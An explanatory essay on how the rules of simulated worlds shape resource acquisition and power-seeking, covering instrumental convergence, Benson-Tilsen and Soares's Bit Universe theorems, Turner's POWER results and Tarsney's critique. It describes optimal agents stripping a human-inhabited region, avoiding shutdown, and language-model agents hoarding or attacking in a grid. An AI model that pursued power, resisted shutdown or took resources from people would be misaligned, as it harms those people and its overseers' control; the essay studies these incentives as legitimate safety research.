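# How the physics of simulated worlds shapes power-seeking and resource acquisition

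## What counts as the physics of a simulated world

A simulated world is a computer program that tracks a place, the objects in it and the agents that act there, and updates them step by step according to fixed rules chosen by its designer. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software, have built such worlds for about as long as digital computers have existed. Machine-learning researchers now train and test AI agents in them. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, notes that biologists can take physics and chemistry as given, while the designer of a virtual world has to decide how matter and energy behave in it. Taylor expects those decisions to have large effects on what evolves, but adds that nobody has yet worked out exactly what those effects are.

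For questions about power and resources, a simulated world's physics is the set of rules that determine what agents can create, destroy, move, store, block or take, and what they must give up to do so. These rules have little to do with gravity or friction. A resource is anything an agent can have that lets it do things it otherwise could not, including tools and good positions as well as food. It is an open question whether changing the physics affects whether agents come to gather resources and seek power as means to other ends.

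### One foraging world, one rule at a time

*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) describes a simple world, a grid of 100 by 100 tiles with plants and at most 2,500 agents. An agent starts with 65 units of energy, loses 0.1 at every step and 1 more for every action, and dies when its energy falls below zero. Each plant provides 20 units. Once an agent reaches 85 units, it can produce one offspring, which uses 30 units. An agent's starting energy therefore lasts about 59 steps if it acts at every step and 650 if it never acts. Each plant adds about 18 steps for an agent that always acts.

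Upkeep drains an agent's reserves, and the agent dies when they reach zero, so it has to gather some food whatever else it does. Without upkeep, it could sit on its tile forever and would need some other reason to gather. But upkeep only requires an agent to gather enough food to survive. Whether a surplus is useful depends on the other rules.

A designer can also fix the total amount of matter in a world, a rule called conservation, but many worlds lack it. In Tierra and Avida, whose inhabitants are self-copying computer programs, a program builds its offspring "out of thin air", as Taylor puts it, without collecting parts from anywhere. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) presents a world that does conserve matter. It is a cellular automaton (a grid whose cells update according to what surrounds them), and its creatures are drifting patches of simulated matter. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven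 AI Scientist* (2025) explains how the total stays constant. Each cell sends its matter along a computed flow, and where the arriving matter overlaps several cells, the program splits it among them in proportion to the overlap.

A world can also conserve one quantity and not another. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid world for more than 60,000 agents that need water, energy and biomass. The total amounts of water and biomass stay constant, but energy disappears when an agent spends it, and new energy slowly grows on loose biomass on the ground. Each newborn needs a set amount of biomass from its parent, so every birth draws on a fixed pool.

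Scarcity, a separate matter, means that supply falls short of what the agents present need or can use, so it depends on the number of agents as much as on the stock. The world of Bejjani and colleagues began with a rich, fixed pool of biomass, and the agents in the water multiplied fast. By step 5,000 they had eaten most of the biomass there, so food in the water was short even though no biomass had left the world. In Tierra, by contrast, building material is unlimited, but processor time and memory run short. Once memory is full, the operating system deletes older programs to make room.

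Rivalry is separate from conservation. A good is rival if one agent's use of it prevents another's. A plant is rival whether or not the world conserves matter, because only one agent can eat it. Code in Tierra is non-rival because a program can read and run a neighbor's instructions but cannot remove them. Conservation adds the stronger requirement that any holder's gain is a loss somewhere else. That loss may fall on the soil rather than on another agent, in which case it creates no conflict between agents.

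Next, regrowth. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) uses logistic regrowth, a standard rule in ecology. In its usual form, a stock *R* in a place that can hold at most *K* grows at each step by

*rR*(1 − *R*/*K*),

where *r* sets the speed. Growth is zero when the place is empty, zero when it is full, and fastest at *R* = *K*/2. An agent that strips a patch bare gives up all the food the patch would have produced. In Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, food likewise regrows faster where other food stands nearby, and faster at the bottom of the map than at the top. Compare the world of *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023), where new food arrives at a constant rate per unit of area and decays at a constant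 rate. Arrivals there do not depend on what the forager left behind, so restraint earns it nothing.

Goods also spoil in that last world. Food on the ground rots, and the agent's own fuel reserve shrinks between meals. In other worlds, goods keep but an agent can store only a limited amount. The cap in the 100-by-100 world is 200 units, enough for about 180 steps of constant activity, and an agent at the cap gains nothing from another plant. In the social metabolism model, any harvest an agent doesn't spend carries over to the next step, so a hoard can be worth a lot there and very little under the other rules.

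A world's physics also determines whether goods can pass from one agent to another. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, let agents on a 30-by-30 grid share energy with neighbors or attack them. An attack eliminates the target and gives its energy directly to the attacker. In Bejjani and colleagues' simulation, a dead agent's resources drop onto the cell where it stood, and the killer has to walk there and eat them before another agent does. Presumably killing for gain is less rewarding under this second rule, all else equal.

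Finally, bodies may block each other. Bejjani and colleagues allow one agent per cell and cancel any move into an occupied one. Since an agent eats only from the cell it stands on, standing on food keeps other agents from eating it. This gives agents something close to possession, even though the rules don't include property.

### How agents come to act in such worlds

An agent is whatever chooses actions in the world, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. The policy maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The training environment is the world in which the policy develops, as opposed to any other world in which researchers later test it. Policies develop in three different ways.

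In reinforcement learning, the designer adds a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error so as to raise the total. The total usually discounts the future:

*G* = *R*₁ + *γR*₂ + *γ*²*R*₃ + …

The discount factor, *γ*, lies between 0 and 1. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 when *γ* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, so people often read the discount factor as a planning horizon. Suppose an agent can eat one plant now, or leave it alone for twenty steps and eat three. At *γ* = 0.9, the three later plants are worth about 0.36 of a plant today, so the agent does best to eat at once. At *γ* = 0.99, they are worth about 2.5 plants today, so it does better to wait. The regrowth rule is the same in both cases, so the claim that a given world favors restraint is incomplete without the planning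 horizon.

Simulated agents can evolve without a reward. In the world of Bejjani and colleagues, a small neural network without memory controls each agent, and a child gets a copy of its parent's network with random noise added. Agents that happen to gather enough to reproduce leave more copies of their networks, and nothing else determines which networks spread. Hamon and colleagues use the same method, except that their networks have memory and an agent reproduces once it has kept its energy above a threshold for long enough. Other artificial evolution does include goals. Taylor notes that in a well-known Avida study the researchers set nine progressively more complex reward functions, so the drive toward complexity came partly from them.

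A language model, by contrast, already has a policy when it is placed in the world. Masumori and Ikegami gave models such as GPT-4o a text description of the grid and a list of actions, with no instruction to survive, and let each carry notes forward for three steps. These runs do not retrain the model, so if it hoards or attacks, the tendency came from its earlier training, and the grid and the wording of the prompt brought it out. Such an experiment can show how a trained policy responds to a set of rules, but not that those rules produced the policy.

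### The instrumental convergence thesis

The theoretical reason to expect resource acquisition comes from writing about advanced AI. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have "drives", including ones to protect themselves and to acquire resources. A drive here is a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a chess robot in *AGI-08 Talk*. A robot that cares only about chess has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It also has a reason to want space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

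Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its usual wording and its name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that obtaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without any urge to do so. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes a similar point with airline passengers, who all bought tickets without valuing the purchase for its own sake.

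Bostrom also allowed for exceptions. An agent with no easy way to acquire resources, or to turn raw matter into something useful, may gain less from expanding than it puts in. A latecomer may find that competitors have already secured everything within reach. Both exceptions depend on what the agent can do in its surroundings, not on what it wants, so the original thesis already leaves some room for the physics of a world to matter.

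Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that neither Omohundro nor Bostrom made much explicit use of the concept of power. Later authors used it more explicitly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and distinguishes it from empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how far an agent's actions can influence its future situation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarizes the formal version, POWER, as roughly a state's average value across many reward functions.

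The thesis concerns agents that have goals and reason about means, so it fits some simulated agents better than others. A memoryless network that turns toward food hardly qualifies as such an agent. According to Arbital, however, reinforcement or natural selection can favor resource-gathering directly, without any reasoning, much as selection gave humans curiosity as a separate urge. An evolved forager may therefore act as if it valued food as a means, even though it has no further goal.

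### Incentive, learned behavior and disposition

A world creates an incentive for a behavior if the best available policy, given an objective and a horizon, includes that behavior. One can sometimes calculate this without running any agents. To show an incentive for acquisition, one must show that it beats the available alternatives, not just that it beats doing nothing. Arbital gives the example of a traveler who could reach San Francisco on a $20,000 ticket. Buying it is better than staying home, but buying a $400 ticket is better still.

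Learned behavior is what agents trained in the world do there, and they can miss an incentive completely. Bejjani and colleagues put food far inland, away from water. Agents with a compass sense consistently evolved long-range trips to fetch it, and did so more reliably on larger maps. Agents without a compass were much less effective in the same terrain. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that agents may also not act on an incentive because they have several goals at once. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Bostrom's thesis moves in one sentence from the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad argues that the second claim is much harder to establish than the first.

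A disposition is behavior that an agent keeps in a different environment. In the main world Hamon and colleagues built, some evolved agents stayed beside food and ate it sparingly, which makes sense where uneaten food seeds more food. To test whether this behavior persisted, the researchers moved 50 agents, one at a time, into small worlds without regrowth. Nine still held back more when food was abundant than when it was sparse, although waiting no longer produced more food. This looks like a fairly harmless habit from the main world, since a lone agent loses little by eating later. The evidence is thin because it comes from one detailed run in a system where three of five runs had collapsed.

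So a proof that acquisition is optimal does not establish that any agent will learn it, and an agent that hoards in its training environment might not hoard in the next one. Anyone who tried to infer the rules of the test world from the behavior of the nine restrained agents would also reach the wrong conclusion.

### Three views and five questions

One view is that acquiring resources helps in almost any world, because nearly every goal is easier to reach with more matter, energy and time, and the local rules mostly affect how agents go about it. Another is that it depends on the structure of the world, because what an agent can reach, keep, block or take determines whether acquiring is worthwhile. A third is that whether agents acquire resources depends on the learner and its training, because agents do what their history has shaped them to do, whether or not it helps them where they now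 are.

These views part on five questions:

1. Does conserving matter change what evolves? It should if structure decides, and a fixed total ought to turn other creatures into something worth eating. Researchers often look for the effect in evolutionary activity, a family of measures of how widely and how long new variants spread.
2. Does scarcity make learning agents fight, share or overharvest? If acquisition pays nearly everywhere, plenty should reduce open conflict without ending the gathering.
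3. Do storage, tools and seizure matter more than scarcity? A hungry agent that can neither keep nor take anything has little to gain from power, at least on the structural view.
4. Do habits of acquisition carry over to a differently stocked world? If training decides, they should persist for a while even where they no longer pay.
5. Do language-model agents respond to the world's rules or to its description? A model that follows incentives should behave alike under two wordings of the same rules, and one that follows associations from its training text may not.

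## The view that acquiring resources pays in almost any world

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence in words and examples, without specifying what a world must be like for the argument to hold. Later researchers defined small mathematical worlds and proved what the best policies in them look like. Their proofs are the strongest support for the view that acquiring resources is useful in almost any world, because they identify the few assumptions the conclusion needs. The proofs concern incentives, not what trained agents learn to do.

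### A universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe as a set of separate regions. Each region is in some state, and at each step the agent takes one action in every region. The agent has a pool of resources, which it can split among the regions in any way. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. The action and the region's state then determine which resources come back. Unsent resources stay in the pool. One action, halting, is always available and needs no resources.

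A resource here can be energy, matter, a technology that makes new actions possible, or a means of reaching a distant region that the agent could not otherwise affect.

The agent has a utility function, a numerical score for states of the universe. The function scores each region separately and adds up the scores. Only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. It picks a plan that ends with the highest possible total. The agent is indifferent to a region if the region's score is the same whatever happens there. It acts in such a region only for the sake of other regions. The setup is meant to answer a common reply to Omohundro, that a powerful machine with no interest in humans would ignore the place where they live.

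The theorems rely on a few definitions. A *null action* returns at most the resources the agent put in. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it used, and at least one action is not null. The agent may need resources to start, but it never loses them. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no starting resources. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that that plan leaves idle.

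Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch", since they take energy to build and later return it. The formal definition is narrower. It requires every step to return what it used, and a panel takes many steps to return the energy used to build it. Investments with delayed returns fit the definition only if one treats the whole period, from investment to full return, as a single step.

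### What the three theorems prove

Theorem 1 shows that if an agent is indifferent to some region, has an optimal plan, and could add a compatible cheap lunch in that region, then at least one optimal plan includes a non-null action there. If the original plan takes only null actions in the region, the proof replaces them with the cheap lunch. Every action in the lunch returns what it used, so the agent's resource pool is at least as large at each step as before, and the agent can still do everything it had planned elsewhere. The other regions end up in the same states, and the agent is indifferent to this one, so the total score does not change. The result is weak because it shows that taking the resources does not harm the agent's goals, but not that it helps.

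Theorem 2 adds a condition that breaks the tie. Let *u* be the best score the agent can get in the other regions without resources from this one. If a compatible cheap lunch would supply the resources for a plan that scores more than *u* in those other regions, then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in this region. A plan with only null actions here gets no new resources from the region, so it scores at most *u* elsewhere. The plan with the lunch scores more than *u* elsewhere, and the region itself adds the same constant to both totals, so the plan with only null actions cannot be optimal.

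Theorem 3 drops the assumption that the agent is indifferent to the region. Let Δ be the gap between the region's best and worst possible scores. If the plan with the lunch beats *u* by more than Δ, every optimal plan still includes a non-null action in the region. The proof assumes the worst case, in which taking the lunch leaves the region in its worst state and abstaining leaves it in its best. Even then, by abstaining the agent would gain at most Δ inside the region and lose more than Δ outside it.

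These theorems assume very little physics. They assume nothing about conservation, regrowth or rivalry, and they don't require other agents to exist. They do require that some action yields more than it uses up, and that the yield is useful somewhere else. MIRI's *New paper*, a short summary from the research institute where Soares worked, describes the second condition as resources being useful enough to outweigh what it takes to extract them. It is hard to think of an interesting world where no action meets both conditions, which is why this view applies so widely.

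However, Theorem 2 guarantees only one resource-producing action in the region, which is far less than taking everything there. The model also includes some physics that favors acquisition, since idle resources never spoil, the pool has no upper limit, and nobody can take anything from it.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a toy example called the Bit Universe to show how strong the incentive can be. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means ruined. At each step the agent can burn one bit per region, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also flip one bit per region from 0 to 1 or back, which uses one unit of energy. Its score is the number of 1s in each region, weighted by how much it values that region.

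Suppose region *h* holds four 1s that the agent does not value, and region *a* holds four 0s that are worth 1 each if it flips them. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves *h* alone, it has to get its energy from *a*, and the best it can do is burn two of the 0s and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the four bits in *h*, it can flip all four in *a* and score 4. This takes five steps, since energy from one step becomes available in the next, but the delay does not lower the score.

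Burning a bit is a free lunch, so Theorem 2 applies, with *u* = 2 and a better plan worth 4. Every optimal plan takes energy from *h*.

Now suppose the agent values each 1 in *h* at *w*. Leaving *h* alone is worth 2 + 4*w*, because the four 1s there now count. Stripping it is still worth 4. By Theorem 3, the agent must take something from *h* if 4 is greater than 2 + 4*w*, so when *w* is less than 0.5. It could also burn two bits in *h* and one in *a*, then flip the remaining three in *a*, for a score of 3 + 2*w*. This compromise is never strictly the best plan, because stripping *h* completely scores higher when *w* is below 0.5, leaving *h* alone scores higher when *w* is above 0.5, and all three plans score 4 when *w* is exactly 0.5. An agent that values the bits in *h* almost half as much as those in *a* therefore treats *h* exactly as an indifferent agent would.

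When *w* is above 0.5, the agent leaves region *h* intact only because it is already in the state the agent prefers. If two of its four bits had been 0s, an agent with *w* = 0.6 would have burned those two and kept the 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent that values a region at all burns or flips the 0s in it until at most one is left. They take this as a warning for anyone living in region *h*, because their preferences about it are unlikely to match the agent's.

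They also prove a general result for an agent that is indifferent to *h* and values every other region. If each region has *m* bits and the other regions start with at least *m* 0s between them, every optimal plan burns all the bits in *h* except possibly one. Suppose a plan left two bits in *h* unburned. If a 0 remains in another region, the agent could burn one of the two bits to flip it. If no 0 remains, the bits burned in *h* could not have supplied enough energy to flip every 0, so the agent must have burned a bit in a region it values. It would have done better to burn one of the two bits in *h* instead and, if the bit it had burned was a 0, to burn the other to flip that 0 to a 1.

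This result depends on how much the agent has left to do and whether it can get energy elsewhere. If region *a* held only two 0s, the agent could flip both with energy from two of the bits in *h*. It would have no use for the other two, but no reason to spare them. If a third region held a large supply of 1s that the agent did not value, it could get all its energy there. *u* would then rise to 4, and Theorem 2 would no longer apply, leaving only the tie in Theorem 1.

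These variations bear on Tipler's argument that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who quote him, reply that even if energy is plentiful elsewhere, one would have to show that stripping the human region uses more resources than it yields. They think this is implausible for Earth, where each square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Their reply works for an agent that can always use more resources. But at least in the Bit Universe, abundance removes the incentive to strip the region for an agent that runs out of things to improve.

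In the model, an agent trades with a region's inhabitants as long as trade brings in more than it could get by force or other means. Whether it trades or takes therefore depends on what it is able to take, which depends partly on physics. This makes cooperation conditional, whereas others had argued that cooperation is useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems would become ethical out of self-interest.

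Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge their model's limits. The agent optimizes perfectly and stands outside the universe it acts on, so it has no body to feed or protect. The model can represent other agents only as part of how a region behaves. They also expect anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious to find the theorems trivial. This seems fair, but the model lets us check whether a given world meets the conditions, which the informal argument did not.

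### Options instead of resources

The designer of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's universe decides what counts as a resource. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, leave resources out. They use the standard model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. Turner and colleagues ask whether the layout of the states favors some actions before anyone has chosen a reward function.

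The main example is a tiny world where an agent starts by entering a room on the left, entering a room on the right, or shutting down for good. It can never return to the starting state. Each room has two states past its entrance. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in only one, and each time it visits the other it must leave on the next step.

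To measure how useful a state *s* is without knowing the agent's goal, Turner and colleagues average over many goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The average is over a chosen distribution of reward functions *R*. *V*(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward any policy can collect from *s* under *R*, and *γ* is the discount factor. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can't control. The fraction in front converts the discounted total into an average per step, so that POWER stays finite as *γ* approaches 1.

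Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down receives the same random number forever, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent in one of the two inner states on the right can choose the better of two random numbers and keep it, so its POWER is their expected maximum, 2/3. On the left, the state where the agent can stay has a POWER of (2/3 + *γ*/2)/(1 + *γ*), which is about 0.59 at *γ* = 0.9. This value falls between the other two because the agent can visit the neighboring state only every other step, even when that state is the better one.

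These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If the only reward is for shutting down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. To get a result that does not depend on such choices, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. They say that one state's options contain a copy of another's if, after swapping the labels of some pairs of states, every path from the second state is also available from the first. Here the options of the inner states on the right contain a copy of those of the inner state on the left. An agent on the right can stay put or alternate, as on the left, and it can also move to the neighboring state and stay there.

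"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that a state whose options contain a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. "Most" means that among the permutations of any reward function, at least as many favor the state with more options as favor the other one. The proof pairs up these permutations. Suppose the right side has more options. A reward function that gives a reward of 1 in both inner states on the left and 0 elsewhere favors the left. Swapping the labels moves those rewards to both inner states on the right, so the new function favors the right. Every reward function that favors the left has a partner like this, and no two share the same partner, so at least as many favor the right as the left.

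Under stricter conditions, they prove that actions keeping more options open also tend to be optimal. As a result, when an agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions give it reason to avoid shutdown, or any other single state it can never leave, as long as it could settle elsewhere. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor avoiding the ghost, even though hardly any resemble the game's actual score.

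*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) simplifies the Pac-Man case to three outcomes, which are dying to the ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so staying alive is optimal more often, because two of the three outcomes require it.

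They also show that the agent need not be optimal. Its decision procedure only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that whenever some parameter setting leads it to choose death, one can rearrange that setting so that it chooses survival. Many procedures qualify, including a simple learning algorithm that tries actions and keeps the best one. A procedure that always picks the same action does not qualify, and neither does a learner too weak to discover its options. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing its reward function could not have made it go to another room.

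The counting argument also suggests how strong the tendency is. If one action leads to many more outcomes than another, correspondingly more parameter settings favor it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* states that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. In this sense, proponents of this view expect richer worlds to produce stronger incentives to seek power.

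### From options to resources

Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding dead ends, but not about gathering resources. They conjecture that an optimal agent that plans far enough ahead will usually gather resources at the expense of other agents. They label this an extrapolation, and Thorstad notes that it comes "without extended argument".

This conjecture is plausible but hard to prove in general. An agent that eats a plant gains all the states it can reach with more energy, but loses every state in which that plant is still standing. The theorem applies only if one of these sets of options contains a copy of the other, which depends on what the energy can do and whether the plant grows back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that the agent is indifferent to the region it takes from. In the setting of Turner and colleagues, a random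 reward function may well assign a high value to the plant.

Going to a state that clearly has more POWER may not be the best move. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With random rewards, the second action is optimal two times out of three. An agent in the more powerful state can reach every long-run destination available from the other state, and more, but for most reward functions the extra destinations aren't worth the detour. Similarly, a forager that needs one tool for one job may do better to fetch that tool than to collect a full set.

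Turner has since become more skeptical of the theorems' usefulness. In a May 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that presents them, he calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims" but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. This objection doesn't affect the theorems as statements about incentives, which is how this section uses them.

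### How much follows from power alone

Tarsney thinks both groups of theorems assume too much to support a thesis about a wide range of situations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume regions with particular rules for producing resources, and Turner and colleagues assume rewards that add up over time. Tarsney's own model is a finite decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events with at least three possible final outcomes. At any point in the tree, each strategy available to the agent gives it a lottery, which is a probability distribution over the final outcomes. An agent has more power when it has a wider set of lotteries to choose from.

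The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is random. Tarsney requires only that the distribution behind it treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of utilities, and gives zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally. The question is then how likely such an agent is to choose a more powerful position over a less powerful one. The answer depends on what "wider" means:

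| Sense in which position A is more powerful than B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | More likely to choose A than B |
| A extends B's lotteries in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers more than B after one relabels the outcomes | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| A extends B's lotteries in every direction after relabeling | More likely to choose A than B |

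Survival fits the first row fairly well. A dead agent has only the lottery that results from doing nothing, and a living agent can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. All-purpose resources such as money or energy could fit the second row, since they can make an agent better at whatever it is trying to do. If they do fit, almost every possible agent prefers to have them and would accept some small risk to get them. But Tarsney calls the connection to resources "a bit more tenuous", because it takes a good deal of idealization to suppose that a resource helps with every possible end. Real choices also tend to close off some possibilities while opening others, so positions that satisfy either of the first two rows are rare.

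The relabeled versions cover more cases, but they can be surprisingly weak. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. One branch leads to a single lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second branch offers more choice, and after relabeling it contains the first. Yet agents take the second branch only if they prefer the second outcome to the first, and a random agent is equally likely to have either preference. The second branch's additional lottery therefore doesn't increase the number of agents that choose it.

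Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions by power can both compare every pair and predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof uses two kinds of power. With a veto, the agent can eliminate one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. With a boost, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. If there are ten outcomes, an agent that is happy with all but one is certain to get what it wants with the veto, and has an 11/12 chance with the boost. An agent that is happy with only one has a 1/9 chance with the veto and a 1/4 chance with the boost. The first agent therefore prefers the veto and the second prefers the boost, so predicting which power most agents would choose requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

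The slogan "more is better for almost any goal" fails once an agent has to choose between different kinds of resources. If a world lets an agent collect either defenses or tools, but not both, the instrumental convergence thesis may not predict which it will collect.

The incompleteness matters much less when an agent could gain absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, which is the best position it could have, whatever its goals. Tarsney points out that expected utility changes smoothly with the lotteries on offer, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive. Agents with very different goals would therefore seek such power if they had a good chance of getting it, unless this required very large sacrifices or their prospects without it were already excellent. Tarsney expects the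 thesis to support relatively few predictions in a world of many competitors, where even the strongest has limited control and pursuing power is risky.

Power in Tarsney's sense is also not inherently rivalrous. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking, so each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. The lone agent in the Bit Universe comes much closer to absolute power than a forager that shares its grid with 2,500 others, so the general argument predicts more about the Bit Universe than about most of the simulated worlds that researchers have built.

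## The view that the structure of the world decides

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems require an action that yields more than it uses up, and a world's rules determine whether it contains a useful action of this kind. On the structural view, this dependence is the most important fact about power-seeking. Changing the rules can eliminate an agent's strong motive for power even if its goal and planning skill stay the same.

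### A universe in two halves

Turner's *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* gives an extreme example. The maker of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can plan and act across roughly the full range of human tasks) gives it a utility function and places it in the right half of a universe. People live in the left half. From then on, neither half can affect the other. The AGI and its maker each score entire histories of the universe by adding one number for the left half to one for the right.

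Whatever happens in the left half adds the same amount to the expected score of every plan the AGI could choose. That cannot change which plan is best, so the AGI has no reason to kill the people there or gain power over them, however badly its maker chose the utility function. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the left half would be a region that none of the agent's actions affect, so the agent could take nothing from it. Each side could even have absolute power over its own half without reducing the other's power, which fits Tarsney's point that power need not be rivalrous.

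The argument assumes that the AGI judges actions by what they would cause. Turner mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that an AGI with a different decision theory could commit to minimizing its maker's utility unless it got what it wanted in the left half. It could presumably do this by filling its own half with things its maker hates.

A commenter objected that the example does not count against Bostrom's thesis, because an agent alone in its half still has reason to preserve itself, improve its thinking and technology, and gather resources. Turner agreed, and said he was targeting a quicker inference, from "a smart AI and humans exist in the same universe" to "the AI finds a way to hurt us". He thinks this inference is usually right but can fail.

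So the wall removes the motive for power over others but not the motive to gather resources, and the AGI may well use up everything in its own half. Agents are separated in the same way whenever researchers run each one alone in its own copy of a world, as Hamon and colleagues did with their 50 transplanted foragers. If an agent hoards in such a world, we learn little about whether it would rob a neighbor, because no other agents were present.

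Another commenter doubted that the wall lowers the stakes at all, arguing that if the maker cares about the right half as much as the left, a badly designed AGI ruins just as much of what the maker values. Turner replied that operating something that can kill you is riskier than operating something that can't, and that most design mistakes would leave the right half worthless but not full of suffering. Because this disagreement is about what people stand to lose, it doesn't affect the claim that the AGI has no motive to interfere with them.

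The wall has to be permanent. If the AGI could use resources to get through it, as an agent can use them for space travel in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, it would have another reason to gather them, because they would give it access to places with more resources.

### The Bit Universe under other rules

Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked through only one set of rules for the Bit Universe, but the example is small enough to try others by hand. In the version described earlier, region *h* holds four 1s that the agent does not value, and region *a* holds four 0s, each worth 1 once flipped. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, flipping a bit uses one, and the agent starts with none. The table changes one rule at a time and keeps the agent and its goal the same.

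| Rules | Best score without touching *h* | Best score using *h* |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 2 | 4 |
| Flipping is free | 4 | 4 |
| Burning uses one unit and yields one | 0 | 0 |
| Energy works only in the region it came from | 2 | 2 |
| Entering *h* costs 1 unit | 2 | 3 |
| Entering *h* costs 2 units | 2 | 2 |
| Entering *h* costs 3 units | 2 | 1 |

If flipping a bit takes no energy, the agent turns every 0 in *a* into a 1. That already gives it the highest possible score there, so resources from *h* can't allow a better plan, and the premise of Theorem 2 is false. Theorem 3 requires an even larger improvement, so it doesn't apply either. Theorem 1 still applies, because burning a bit in *h* is still a free lunch. Some optimal plans therefore burn bits in *h*, but only because doing so does no harm.

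Free flipping also makes region *h* much easier to protect. Under the original rules, the agent spared the 1s in *h* only if it valued them more than half as much as those in *a*. With free flipping, it spares them if it values them at all, because it gains nothing by burning them.

If burning uses as much energy as it yields, no action produces new resources, so there are no cheap lunches and the premise shared by all three theorems fails. The agent in the table can't do anything, because it starts with no energy. If it started with three units, it would flip three of the four 0s in *a* and still want to flip the last one, but burning all of *h* would give it no extra energy to do so. This rule therefore protects *h* even though the agent still wants more, unlike free flipping, which protects *h* by satisfying the agent.

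The third change keeps energy in the region where the agent obtained it. The agent can still fill its pool by burning *h*, and Theorem 1 still applies, but the agent can't use this energy in *a*. Theorem 2 now fails because the lunch no longer supplies what the better plan needs. This rule resembles Turner's wall, except that the agent could still happen to wreck *h*.

An entry fee has a different effect. If the fee is 1 unit of energy, the agent has to burn one of the 0s it cares about to enter *h*. It then burns three bits there and flips its remaining three 0s, which is better than leaving *h* alone. With a fee of 2 it breaks even, and with a fee of 3 it stays out. Theorem 2 does not apply even when the fee is 1, because the entry step uses energy and returns none, and a cheap lunch can't include such a step, but the agent still has an incentive to enter. So when a rule removes a premise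 of the theorem, the proof no longer holds, but one still has to work out the scores to see whether the incentive has gone too.

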